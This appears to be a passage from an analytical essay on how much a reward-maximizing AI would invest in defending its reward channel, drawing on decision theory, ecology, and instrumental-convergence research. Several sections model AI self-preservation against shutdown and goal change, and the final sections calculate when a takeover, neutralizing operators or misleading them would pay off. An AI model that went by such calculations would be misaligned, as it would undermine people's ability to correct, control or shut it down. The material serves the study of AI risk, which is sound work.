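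| Discount factor γ | Always wants more reward | Fixed need, spare time free | Fixed need, $c = 0.2$ | Fixed need, $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 19% | 50% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.999 | 39% | 50% | 50% | 26% |

With an effort penalty of $c = 0.2$, the bounded agent defends less at the two lower discount factors, but still more than the maximizer. At $c = 1$, the two agents have the same condition for defending, because a maximizer that defends for a full step gives up a full step's reward. A ceiling on reward therefore lowers defence only when spare effort is penalized, and lowers it below the maximizer's level only when $c$ is above 1.

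A goal that takes little effort to fulfil leaves more effort to spare. Time-minimizing birds have other uses for that effort, such as resting, but an AI system might have none besides long-term investment. This qualifies a suggestion in *Superintelligence 12* that such goals should make long-term investments less valuable compared with working directly on the goal.

Securing a reward source could conflict with an agent's other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. So showing that an agent has some reason to seek power doesn't show how much power it will seek or what it will sacrifice to get it. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger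 claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

One way this could happen is what Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", where an agent can feasibly achieve so much of one goal that it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. A low ceiling on the value of reward prevents this, but only if the agent also cares about something besides reward. If all possible reward is worth at most 100 to an agent, and harming people counts as a loss of 1,000, then no amount of reward can outweigh the harm. If the value of reward has no ceiling, some amount will always be enough, though the agent may have no realistic way to get it.

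### Rules that stop short of the maximum

Bostrom's agent keeps checking because it always chooses the best available option. One reader of the summary suggested letting it treat 89 to 95% certainty as good enough. Decision theorists call this *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that meets some standard without looking for the best one.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses such an agent in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Its target is nine expected paperclips, so being 90% sure of having ten is enough. It doesn't then make more paperclips or obsessively count the ones it has.

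Satisficing doesn't necessarily lead to modest defence, however. In the time-budget model with γ = 0.99, an agent expects 50 points without defence and 71 with the best defence. If it is satisfied with 60, it can spend anywhere from about 5% to 39% of its time on defence. An agent that picked at random from this range would spend 22% on average, slightly more than the maximizer's 19%.

Stuart Armstrong worries that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer expects to achieve at least as much as a satisficer with the same goal, unless others penalize it for being a maximizer. For a satisficer that can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer may therefore be the easiest way to reach its target.

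A comment on the essay describes a case where a satisficer can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer. Her target is an expected nine paperclips, and she enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

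This case depends on the contestant choosing one move at a time. Another reader replied that she could pick the best overall strategy from the start and never need to rewrite herself, though she would then be acting like a maximizer anyway. Others may object that a satisficer which already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. Stuart Armstrong answers that becoming a maximizer would also meet the target, so the rule doesn't forbid it. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the satisficer wants to become a maximizer, as the essay's title claims. In such a case the satisficer is indifferent, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties.

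The agent's behavior also depends on how its target is defined. If its target is an expected total of nine paperclips, it will accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected total is ten. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to it, it will reject this gamble and try to make sure of nine. But then it is maximizing a bounded objective, and Bostrom's argument applies to it again.

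Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that satisficers also tend to stay alive. In one of their examples, the video-game character Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Turner and Tadepalli consider all six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A satisficer that picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two of the six cases and has an even chance in the other four. No outcome takes more resources to reach than another, so the example doesn't show how much a satisficer would give up to survive.

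### Choosing from what people might do

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called *quantilization*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in its position, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, so with $q = 0.1$ it picks from the top tenth.

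A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the highest-reward tenth of a base distribution of actions, so it is at most ten times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. Its expected harm is therefore also at most ten times as high, however harmful each action is. If the base distribution is human behavior and people would seize control of their own grader one time in a million, the quantilizer would do so at most one time in 100,000, even if no other action earns as much reward and a maximizer would therefore always do it.

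The same limit helps with Stuart Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. Building one may be a good way to satisfice, but people rarely do it, so a quantilizer that chooses from human-like actions would rarely do it either. This protection comes from the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli find that a quantilizer tends towards survival, as the other agents do, when every outcome in its base distribution is equally likely.

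Securing a reward channel may take many actions, though, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a takeover needs six steps, each of which a person would take one time in ten. A person would complete all six only one time in a million. But if each step has the highest expected reward of the actions available at that point, it makes up the entire top tenth of the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one step at a time is certain to take all six. Choosing a complete plan at the start would restore the tenfold limit, but the agent would need a base distribution over complete plans.

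Ryan Carey, in *When to use quantilization* (2019), explains when quantilization is the best available rule. Taylor proved that if designers know only the average hidden harm of ordinary actions, no other rule gives a better guarantee against harm for the same expected reward. A rule that relied more heavily on one action could do very badly if that action hid most of the harm. But the guarantee is useless if even ordinary actions can lead to unlimited harm, since ten times an unlimited harm is still unlimited. Carey thinks unlimited harm is a realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, where the only safe choice would be to imitate people exactly.

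Cohen and colleagues also have concerns about using quantilization to stop an agent from intervening in its reward. An AI safety forum's reference entry, *Quantilization*, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. They are useful here mainly because they show that an agent can seek reward without taking every opportunity to protect it.

### Guarding a source or enlarging it

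An agent with an unbounded objective has another use for its effort, which is to make the source bigger. Suppose that reward arrives in proportion to the size of the source, and that the agent splits each step between guarding the source and enlarging it. A full step of enlarging makes the source grow by a fraction $g$, and defence works as before. If the agent wants the largest expected source after 1,000 steps, it should choose the share $x$ that maximizes

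$$\bigl(1+g(1-x)\bigr)\bigl(1-h(x)\bigr),$$

which is the average growth per step after allowing for the chance of losing everything.

| Growth from a full step of enlarging | Best share spent on defence | Hazard per step that remains | Chance of still having the source after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.000045% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.10% | 37% |
| 5% | 7% | 0.48% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0% | 1% | 0.004% |

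At 5% growth, the agent almost certainly ends up with nothing. It accepts this because the source, if it survived, would be so large that its expected size is still about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times its starting size. At 20% growth, the agent doesn't defend the source at all.

In this example, a bounded agent with no use for a source more than twice the present size would put far more effort into defence than an unbounded one, even at 5% growth. It could spend 90% of its time on defence while doubling the source over about 140 steps, and then do nothing but defend it. Its chance of still having the source after 1,000 steps would be above 99.9%.

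Growth can also remove the upper limit that discounting usually puts on total reward. A discounted total is bounded if reward per step is capped, but here the expected reward rises by about 4% per step when $g$ is 5%. At γ = 0.99, discounting removes only 1% per step, so the discounted value of later steps keeps rising. Discounting would outweigh the growth only if γ were below about 0.96.

Finally, suppose the agent gets no reward until it stops enlarging the source and collects. With γ = 0.99, it always expects to gain by waiting one more step, so it has no best time to collect, and if it waits forever it gets nothing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an abstract example of the same problem, in which the agent should eventually take a certain action but taking it one step later is always better, so no policy is optimal. The paper avoids such cases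 by requiring the objective to be continuous, which rules out this kind of jump in value between waiting a very long time and waiting forever.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

An agent may also risk its present source on a gamble. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Next he offers 100 years with a probability of $0.999^2$, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the prize is $10^{50{,}000}$ years, and the chance of receiving it is less than one in $10^{21}$.

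Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of choice must be reckless, timid, or non-transitive. Under a *reckless* theory, any sure gain is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. Under a *timid* theory, even a tiny increase in risk is sometimes not worth taking, however much larger the prize becomes. Under a *non-transitive* theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

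An agent that maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when its value has no upper bound. If a sure gain is worth $v$ and a gamble succeeds with probability $p$, the agent prefers the gamble when the prize is worth more than $v/p$. With an unbounded objective, there is always such a prize. If value has a ceiling $M$, the gamble is worth at most $pM$, so the agent refuses it whenever $p$ is below $v/M$.

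An agent whose present source is worth 90 points and whose ceiling is 100 will refuse to stake that source on any gamble with less than a 90% chance of success. Without a ceiling, it would stake the source on a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion points, because that gamble is worth 1,000 points on average. The closer a bounded agent is to its ceiling, the more it can lose relative to what it can gain, and the more it cares about small risks to its source. An agent near its ceiling therefore fits Cohen's picture of an ever-more-secure fortress better than an agent that always wants more.

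An unbounded objective can also favour extreme defence. If another shield has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a future worth a trillion points, its expected value is 1,000 points. The agent may neglect its reward source or fortify it heavily, depending on which remote possibility has the highest expected value.

An agent can value each extra unit of reward less than the last and still be reckless. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training systems that would take $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. Such a system would turn down many gambles that a risk-neutral one would accept, but the value it places on reward could still rise without limit, as a logarithm does. Beckstead and Thomas point out that diminishing value prevents recklessness only if it diminishes fast enough to put a ceiling on total value.

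A designer could instead have the agent ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. If it ignored risks under one in a million, it would have no reason to build the later layers of Cohen's fortress. But the result depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. It might ignore a thousand separate threats that each have a one-in-ten-million chance, yet act on them if it grouped them into a single risk of about one in 10,000. Beckstead and Thomas consider a version that avoids this problem by discounting only the most extreme outcomes, but they find that it leads to an especially implausible kind of timidity.

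Ceilings also have odd consequences. Suppose an agent's objective counts the reward received by all copies of it, up to some maximum. If distant copies have already earned nearly that much, the agent has little reason to protect its own reward channel, even if it can't affect those copies and nothing nearby has changed. Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar objection to timid moral theories. They argue that helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty can't become trivial just because many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies. This is a good reason to doubt a ceiling on moral value, but a weaker reason not to build one into a machine, since its designers may care more about what it does than about whether its preferences are reasonable.

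In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's offers by saying that people can put formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results. An agent that chooses by calculating expected value could do the same only if its design allowed exceptions.

### When expected value has no answer

For some unbounded objectives, the expected-value calculation doesn't give an answer. Suppose an agent considers an endless list of hypotheses about what defending its channel will bring, where the $n$th has a probability of $1/2^n$ and a payoff of $3^n$ points. The first contributes 1.5 points to the expected value, the next 2.25, then about 3.4, and the contributions keep growing, so the total has no finite value.

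Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that if an agent takes every computable hypothesis seriously, as AIXI does, its expected value never converges for a computable objective that is unbounded. The agent must give each hypothesis at least some minimum probability, which a program can calculate from the hypothesis's place on a list. Using a sequence that grows faster than any program can calculate, de Blanc shows that the rewards under infinitely many hypotheses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Each of these hypotheses adds a term of at least 1 in absolute value to the expected value sum, so the sum cannot converge. For a computable objective that is bounded, expected value always converges.

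*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. If the objective has no upper bound, the expected value of every policy is either infinite or undefined, so the agent can't rank guarding the channel above ignoring it. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about what it perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption, since it is like caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. The assumption is natural for a reward maximizer, because reward is something the agent receives.

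De Blanc suggests that a bounded objective may be the simplest solution. Another solution is to consider fewer hypotheses, which any practical system would have to do anyway. With a short enough list, the sum is finite and the agent can choose. But if the list includes a few hypotheses with vast rewards, they may largely determine the resources the agent devotes to defence, and adding or removing one could change that amount completely.

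Discounted reward with a cap per step is also bounded, but it has its own row below because discounting limits defence even when the agent always prefers more reward.

| Objective | What stops the agent from adding defence | What removes that stop |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with a cap on reward per step | The reward given up now is worth more than the later reward saved | Defence that takes away no reward |
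| Bounded, with a fixed need in every step | Spare effort has a better use, or more defence would cut into the need | No other use for spare effort, which then all goes to defence |
| Bounded, with a fixed total | Another check costs or risks more than the doubt it removes | Checks that cost and risk nothing |
| Unbounded | Enlarging the source, or gambling on a larger one, promises more | A source that can't grow, or a small chance that defence protects something vast |

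## What the formal results on instrumental convergence show about cost

How much effort a reward maximizer devotes to defence depends on the details of its objective. Other researchers try to predict what an agent will do when its objective is unknown. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with many different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Bostrom gave the best-known statement of it, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized part of it as theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

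They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal here is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state of the agent's world. For each goal, let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most discounted reward that an agent could expect if it started in state $s$. Averaging this over a probability distribution of goals gives the state's average optimal value. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can't influence, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

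$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or go to a junction, from which it must move to one of three rooms and stay there. Each of these five states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

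If γ is close to 1, the agent's single step at the junction hardly affects its choice. It goes there whenever the best room gives more reward than shutdown. Each of the four lasting states is equally likely to give the most reward, so the agent stays on in three quarters of the draws.

The general theorems rely on symmetry. If a goal makes shutdown the best state, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of the rooms produces a goal that makes that room the best. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues count all the ways to rearrange the same rewards among the states, and find that at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. More generally, at least as many rearrangements favour one action as another if the futures the first makes possible include a relabelled copy of those the second makes possible.

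That condition is hard to meet exactly. For an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future, a looser one is enough, because only the states or cycles where it ends up matter. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most goals favour avoiding it if there are several other places to stay. The theorem doesn't show which route the agent takes to its final state or cycle. An action can also lead to more power and yet be favoured by fewer goals. In one environment that Turner and colleagues analyse, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet two thirds of evenly distributed goals favour the second action, because gaining the extra power is usually a detour.

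### From the number of goals to a price

The definition of power also gives a price, at least on average. Rearranging it shows that

$$\text{average optimal value} = \text{average reward for the state} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}.$$

The junction and shutdown have the same average reward, and their powers differ by 1/4. Averaged over all goals, reaching the junction instead of shutdown is therefore worth $\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ points. The share of goals that favour the junction is $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{4}$, which changes much less with $\gamma$. The last column of the table shows this share if the agent also gives up 10 points once, on reaching the junction.

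| Discount factor γ | Goals that favour staying on | Average worth of staying on, in points | Goals that favour it at a price of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 2.25 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 24.75 | 65% |
| 0.999 | 75% | 250 | 74% |
| Average reward | 75% | no limit | 75% |

At γ = 0, the agent compares its options only by the next state's reward, so the extra rooms make no difference. As γ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the share of goals that favour staying on barely changes, but the value of staying on rises more than a hundredfold.

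An agent that maximizes average reward ignores the one-off loss of 10 points because any single loss, however large, averages to zero over an endless future. So the theorem that covers the widest range of environments applies to agents that no one-off loss would deter. A recurring loss would still matter to them. If staying on lost them a quarter of a point at every step, only about half the goals would favour it. Turner and colleagues prove that power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, but they leave a similar result about optimal actions to future work.

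The count also doesn't depend on how far apart the rewards are. If every reward fell between 0.500 and 0.501, staying on would still be better in three quarters of the draws when γ is close to 1. But at γ = 0.99, no agent would give up more than a tenth of a point to stay on.

### When the goal is known

Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply to individual goals as well as to distributions. This is easy to misread. For any given goal, most *rearrangements* of it favour keeping options open, but the goal itself may not. Suppose shutdown pays 0.9 and the rooms pay 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the 24 ways to assign these four rewards, 18 favour staying on. An agent with the original assignment will still shut itself down, and would give up reward to be able to. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post on the results, accordingly describes them as a regularity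 across goals, and not as a guide to when someone should seek power for their own goals. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical models of reinforcement learning.)

One of Thorstad's central objections is that an agent maximizes its own values, not rearrangements of them, so the number of rearrangements that favor power-seeking matters only if training could easily have produced those values instead. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and being able to blackmail or murder her as well doesn't make a crime more likely. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions and that some rearrangements are more likely than others, but reply that it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems don't model training, so they can't settle this disagreement.

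The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had nine states where the agent could stay, three quarters of the draws in the small example would favour Dreamland over the three rooms. A sensible agent might regard all nine states as equally worthless, in which case the number of states would no longer predict its choice.

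A reward maximizer's goal is already specified, so there is no need to count how many possible goals favor staying on. Because it seeks reward through its channel and gets none after shutdown, it prefers to stay on if it expects any positive reward. How much it would give up to do so depends on how much reward it expects, how heavily it discounts that reward, and how likely it is to lose the reward anyway.

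### Other decision rules, and resources with a price

Turner and Tadepalli extended the results beyond agents that choose the best option to any decision rule that is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings, such as the goal it receives, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Satisficers are one example. Even an agent that always picked the outcome worth *least* to it would stay on in three quarters of the draws, since the worst of the four lasting states is also a room three times out of four. The usefulness of power for that agent's goals could hardly explain why it gives something up to get power.

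Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, adds that a larger share of settings leads to power-seeking as the power at stake grows. The reward worth giving up to keep options open need not grow nearly as much as the number of options. With 99 rooms instead of three, 99% of goals would favour staying on, but the average benefit of staying on would rise only from 0.25 to 0.49 points per step, because no room can give more than 1 point.

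The thesis also proposes *attainable utility preservation*, a way to discourage agents from seeking power. The agent earns reward for its task but loses some whenever it changes its ability to complete a range of other tasks. Turner found that this made agents more cautious in small grid worlds, even when the other tasks were random, and then tested it in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Because the penalty is subtracted from reward, it can limit an agent that would ignore how much electricity it uses.

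*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, models an agent that must use resources to acquire more. According to Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the model divides the world into regions, and the agent decides at each step how to allocate its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources it yields. The agent takes resources from a region when doing so yields more than it uses, even if the agent doesn't care what happens to that region. For example, if clearing a region uses 3 units, the agent will clear it for a yield of 5, which leaves 2 extra units to use elsewhere, but not for a yield of 2.

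This comes closest to the sunbird's problem, because the agent spends the same thing it gains. But whether a real agent would find most resources worth taking depends on numbers that the model assumes. Tarsney adds that results based on such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

A trained system might also give up too much to gain power. The theorems treat power as worth only what it can later achieve, but a system could learn to value the means for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that must pass through a preparatory state, where it loses 1 point, to reach a goal worth many points. After reaching the goal, it has a long wait before it can try again. If its learned reward function mistakenly gives the preparatory state even a twentieth of the goal's reward,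 the agent maximizes its learned reward by staying there forever, and its designers lose a point at every step. The paper shows that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can cause this mistake, because people often choose things for what they lead to.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes the claim that power or resources would be useful to an agent from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom's argument conflates the two. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt would probably fail. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise be irrational to gather resources first, since this would delay the delivery.

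Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at so little cost that the distinction hardly matters. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer is strong when the desires are unknown, but weaker for a reward maximizer, whose costs are delay, forgone reward and the risk of provoking a loss. Greater ability could reduce all three without changing what the agent wants, though not necessarily to zero.

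Gallow also tests the thesis by assuming that an agent's desires are random. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. This is compatible with the result from Turner and colleagues, as the example of the three rooms shows. The agent is as likely to prefer shutdown as any one room, but it is more likely to prefer the junction to shutdown because the junction gives access to all three rooms. Gallow does find biases towards acts that allow more choices later, towards acts that leave less to chance, and towards keeping one's present desires.

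A bias towards having more choices needn't be a bias towards survival. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the agent has random desires and commits to a plan at the start, then, other things being equal, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette. Since its desires are random, death is no more likely to be bad for it than any other outcome.

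Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more likely, the definition needs a point of comparison. Sharadin considers several fixed ones, such as doing nothing, and finds counterexamples to each. A better account compares the act with a particular alternative, so gathering resources may promote a goal compared with one act but not with another. Sharadin concludes that this undermines the blanket claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

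Ecologists make the same kind of comparison when they ask what else a bird could do with its time. In the earlier example of a reward channel worth 100 points, four units of protection were better than none but worse than three. Someone who believes in instrumental convergence can accept this and name the alternatives, but would then have to show that taking more resources is better than those alternatives.

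Sharadin also thinks that any such reasons to acquire extreme resources are probably very weak. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point, that AI systems may want power but not enough to seek human extinction, much as a state may seek power without destroying all its rivals. This is a good objection when the agent would have to give up something it values, but even a very weak reason can decide what an agent does with resources it has no other use for.

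### What an agent would risk for power

Tarsney defends a limited version of the instrumental convergence thesis that does bear on cost. Suppose an agent in one position can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could in another, and can also shift the probabilities further in every direction. Tarsney proves that an expected-utility maximizer that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad result to get the stronger position. How small the risk must be depends on the agent's goals.

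Most real choices involve giving up one kind of control for another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices without more information about goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each.

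An agent that values one outcome at 0 and every other outcome at 1 gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second. The first agent would therefore give up as much as 1/6 for the first position, and the second agent would give up the same amount for the second position. A reward maximizer already close to its maximum reward resembles the first agent, because it mainly wants to rule out a few bad outcomes. One that could still gain a great deal may care more about reaching its best outcome.

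Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would attract an agent with almost any goal, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt cost too much. Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would try if success were unlikely and failure costly, noting that an answer requires well-founded assumptions about both goals and costs.

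A variation on the three rooms shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose an agent is in a lasting state and could attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, it can choose among three other lasting states, and if it fails, it ends up in a fifth. If chance sets all five rewards as before and the agent cares about the long run, the attempt is worthwhile in 52.5% of draws, because failure is as likely to be an improvement as a loss. If failure always gives zero reward, as it would for a reward maximizer that lost its channel, the figure falls to 7.5%. Results for random goals are therefore weak evidence about the risks that a reward maximizer would take.

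Even so, the argument for caution doesn't require a precise figure. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

### Whether an agent should protect its goals

Bostrom's list of convergent means also includes keeping one's present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue one of its goals.

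One reader who replied to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong considers this a debate over words. This reader worries about agents that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, whether or not anyone calls that a goal. Another reply is that AI systems may well judge the whole future by their present values, partly because people do this and developers have no good plan for building very useful systems that don't.

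How much an agent would give up to protect its goal depends on how it judges the future. Suppose it expects 10 points if it keeps its goal. If it lets its designers change the goal, its later actions will be worth 2 points by the old goal and 12 by the new one. An agent that judges the future by its present goal would give up as much as 8 points to prevent the change. An agent that judges each future step by the goal it will have then would give up as much as 2 points to allow it. This second agent resembles the standard agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. It has no reason to protect its present reward function for the function's own sake, but it still has reason to prevent changes that would leave it with less reward.

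## Contests and payments when people can respond

In the time-budget model, more defence always lowered the hazard, but rivals and overseers can respond. Strong defences may lead them to give up or to push harder. An agent that plans well has to allow for this before it decides how much to defend.

In 1976 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker published a theory of asymmetric contests, in which the two opponents differ in some way that both can notice. One may be stronger, have more to gain, or simply have got there first. Suppose food is worth 4 units to either animal, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth 10. If the animals are evenly matched, a fight gives each of them (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. A challenger should therefore leave if the owner is certain to fight. "Owners fight and challengers leave" is a stable rule even if owners are no stronger, because neither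 side does better by breaking it alone. (The opposite rule, in which owners always give way, is stable for the same reason.)

If one animal is stronger, the odds also matter. A challenger gains by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 10/14, or about 71%. But the owner's chance is then below 29%, so the owner should leave. Whatever the odds, the two animals' expected results add up to 4 − 10 = −6, so a fight can't be worthwhile for both. When the harm from injury is greater than the value of the food, animals that know the odds should settle the matter without a serious fight.

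Ecologists had generally predicted more aggression where food was easier to defend. Dubois and Giraldeau (2005), in *Fighting for Resources*, questioned this because the earlier models gave owners and challengers the same decision. An owner decides whether to resist an attack, while a challenger decides whether to attack at all. Suppose the food is still worth 4 but the loss from an injury is only 1. If the owner wins 70% of fights, a challenger expects 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so it attacks. If a better position lets the owner win 90%, the challenger expects −0.5 and stays away, so making the food easier to defend has stopped the fighting.

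In Dubois and Giraldeau's model, fights become more frequent as a group grows, then less frequent once it is large. Animals become less aggressive when clumps of food are very rich. A higher density of clumps leads to more fights and more aggressive animals, as the older models would suggest. Most existing experiments agreed with the model, but Dubois and Giraldeau called for direct tests of its predictions.

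### How much each side spends

Economists often use a simple contest in which each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If an agent spends $x$ to keep control of its reward channel and people spend $y$ to take it back, the agent wins with probability $x/(x+y)$. Let winning be worth $A$ to the agent and $P$ to the people, each measured in units of that side's own spending. The agent chooses $x$ to maximize

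$$A\,\frac{x}{x+y} - x.$$

Another unit of spending raises the agent's chance by $y/(x+y)^2$, so the agent stops when $Ay/(x+y)^2 = 1$. People stop when $Px/(x+y)^2 = 1$. Together these give $x/y = A/P$, and

$$x = \frac{A^2P}{(A+P)^2}, \qquad y = \frac{AP^2}{(A+P)^2}.$$

| Worth of winning to people (agent's is 1) | Agent spends | People spend | Agent's chance of winning | Agent's average gain after spending |
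|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 10% | 0.01 |

With equal stakes, the two sides together spend half the prize's value. If people value the outcome nine times as much as the agent does, the agent spends 0.09 and wins one time in ten. When the hazard was fixed, greater danger generally gave an agent more reason to defend itself. Here, a determined opponent makes the agent spend less, because each unit of spending adds so little to its chance of winning.

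The agent also spends 0.09 when people care only a ninth as much as it does, and then it wins nine times out of ten. An agent spends most on defence when the two sides are closely matched, so low spending is poor evidence that it is weak.

Greater ability can have the same effect as a larger stake. Suppose people still care nine times as much as the agent does, but each unit the agent spends is now as effective as nine were before. The contest is even again, and the agent raises its spending from 0.09 to 0.25. If each unit were as effective as 81, the agent would win 90% of the time and could cut its spending back to 0.09. So an agent that is becoming more capable might first spend more on the contest and later spend less.

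This model makes a contest look too attractive to the weaker side. In the model, a loser gives up only the effort it put in, so a little effort is worthwhile even when the chance of winning is very small. An agent that tries and fails to take control of its reward channel may lose much more, because people may switch it off.

### When the opponent is also the supplier

The people who might correct or shut down an AI system also supply its electricity, hardware and repairs, and often its reward. An agent that fights them and loses may forfeit what they would have given it anyway, and even a win may destroy part of the prize. A sunbird does not face this problem, because its rivals give it nothing and the flowers would still produce nectar if those rivals all disappeared.

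Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, compares four responses to human control: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the people in charge, and removing them. Suppose an agent would earn 100 points if nobody intervened, but there is a 20% chance that people will shut it down and leave it with nothing. Complying is then worth 80 points on average. If the agent could earn only 70 without people to keep things running, even a takeover certain to succeed would make it worse off. If it could earn 90 without them, and a failed takeover led to shutdown, a takeover would be worth trying only if its chance of success were above 80/90, or about 89%. Clark calls a failed attempt the most reliable way to trigger the intervention the agent wanted to escape.

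This dependence protects humanity as a whole better than it protects the people in charge of the agent. As Clark points out, an agent that neutralized only its operators would lose little of what it needs, because most of its supplies come from everyone else. It might also mislead the operators about what it was doing, or become so useful that nobody wanted to interrupt it, and outsiders might not recognize either as a contest.

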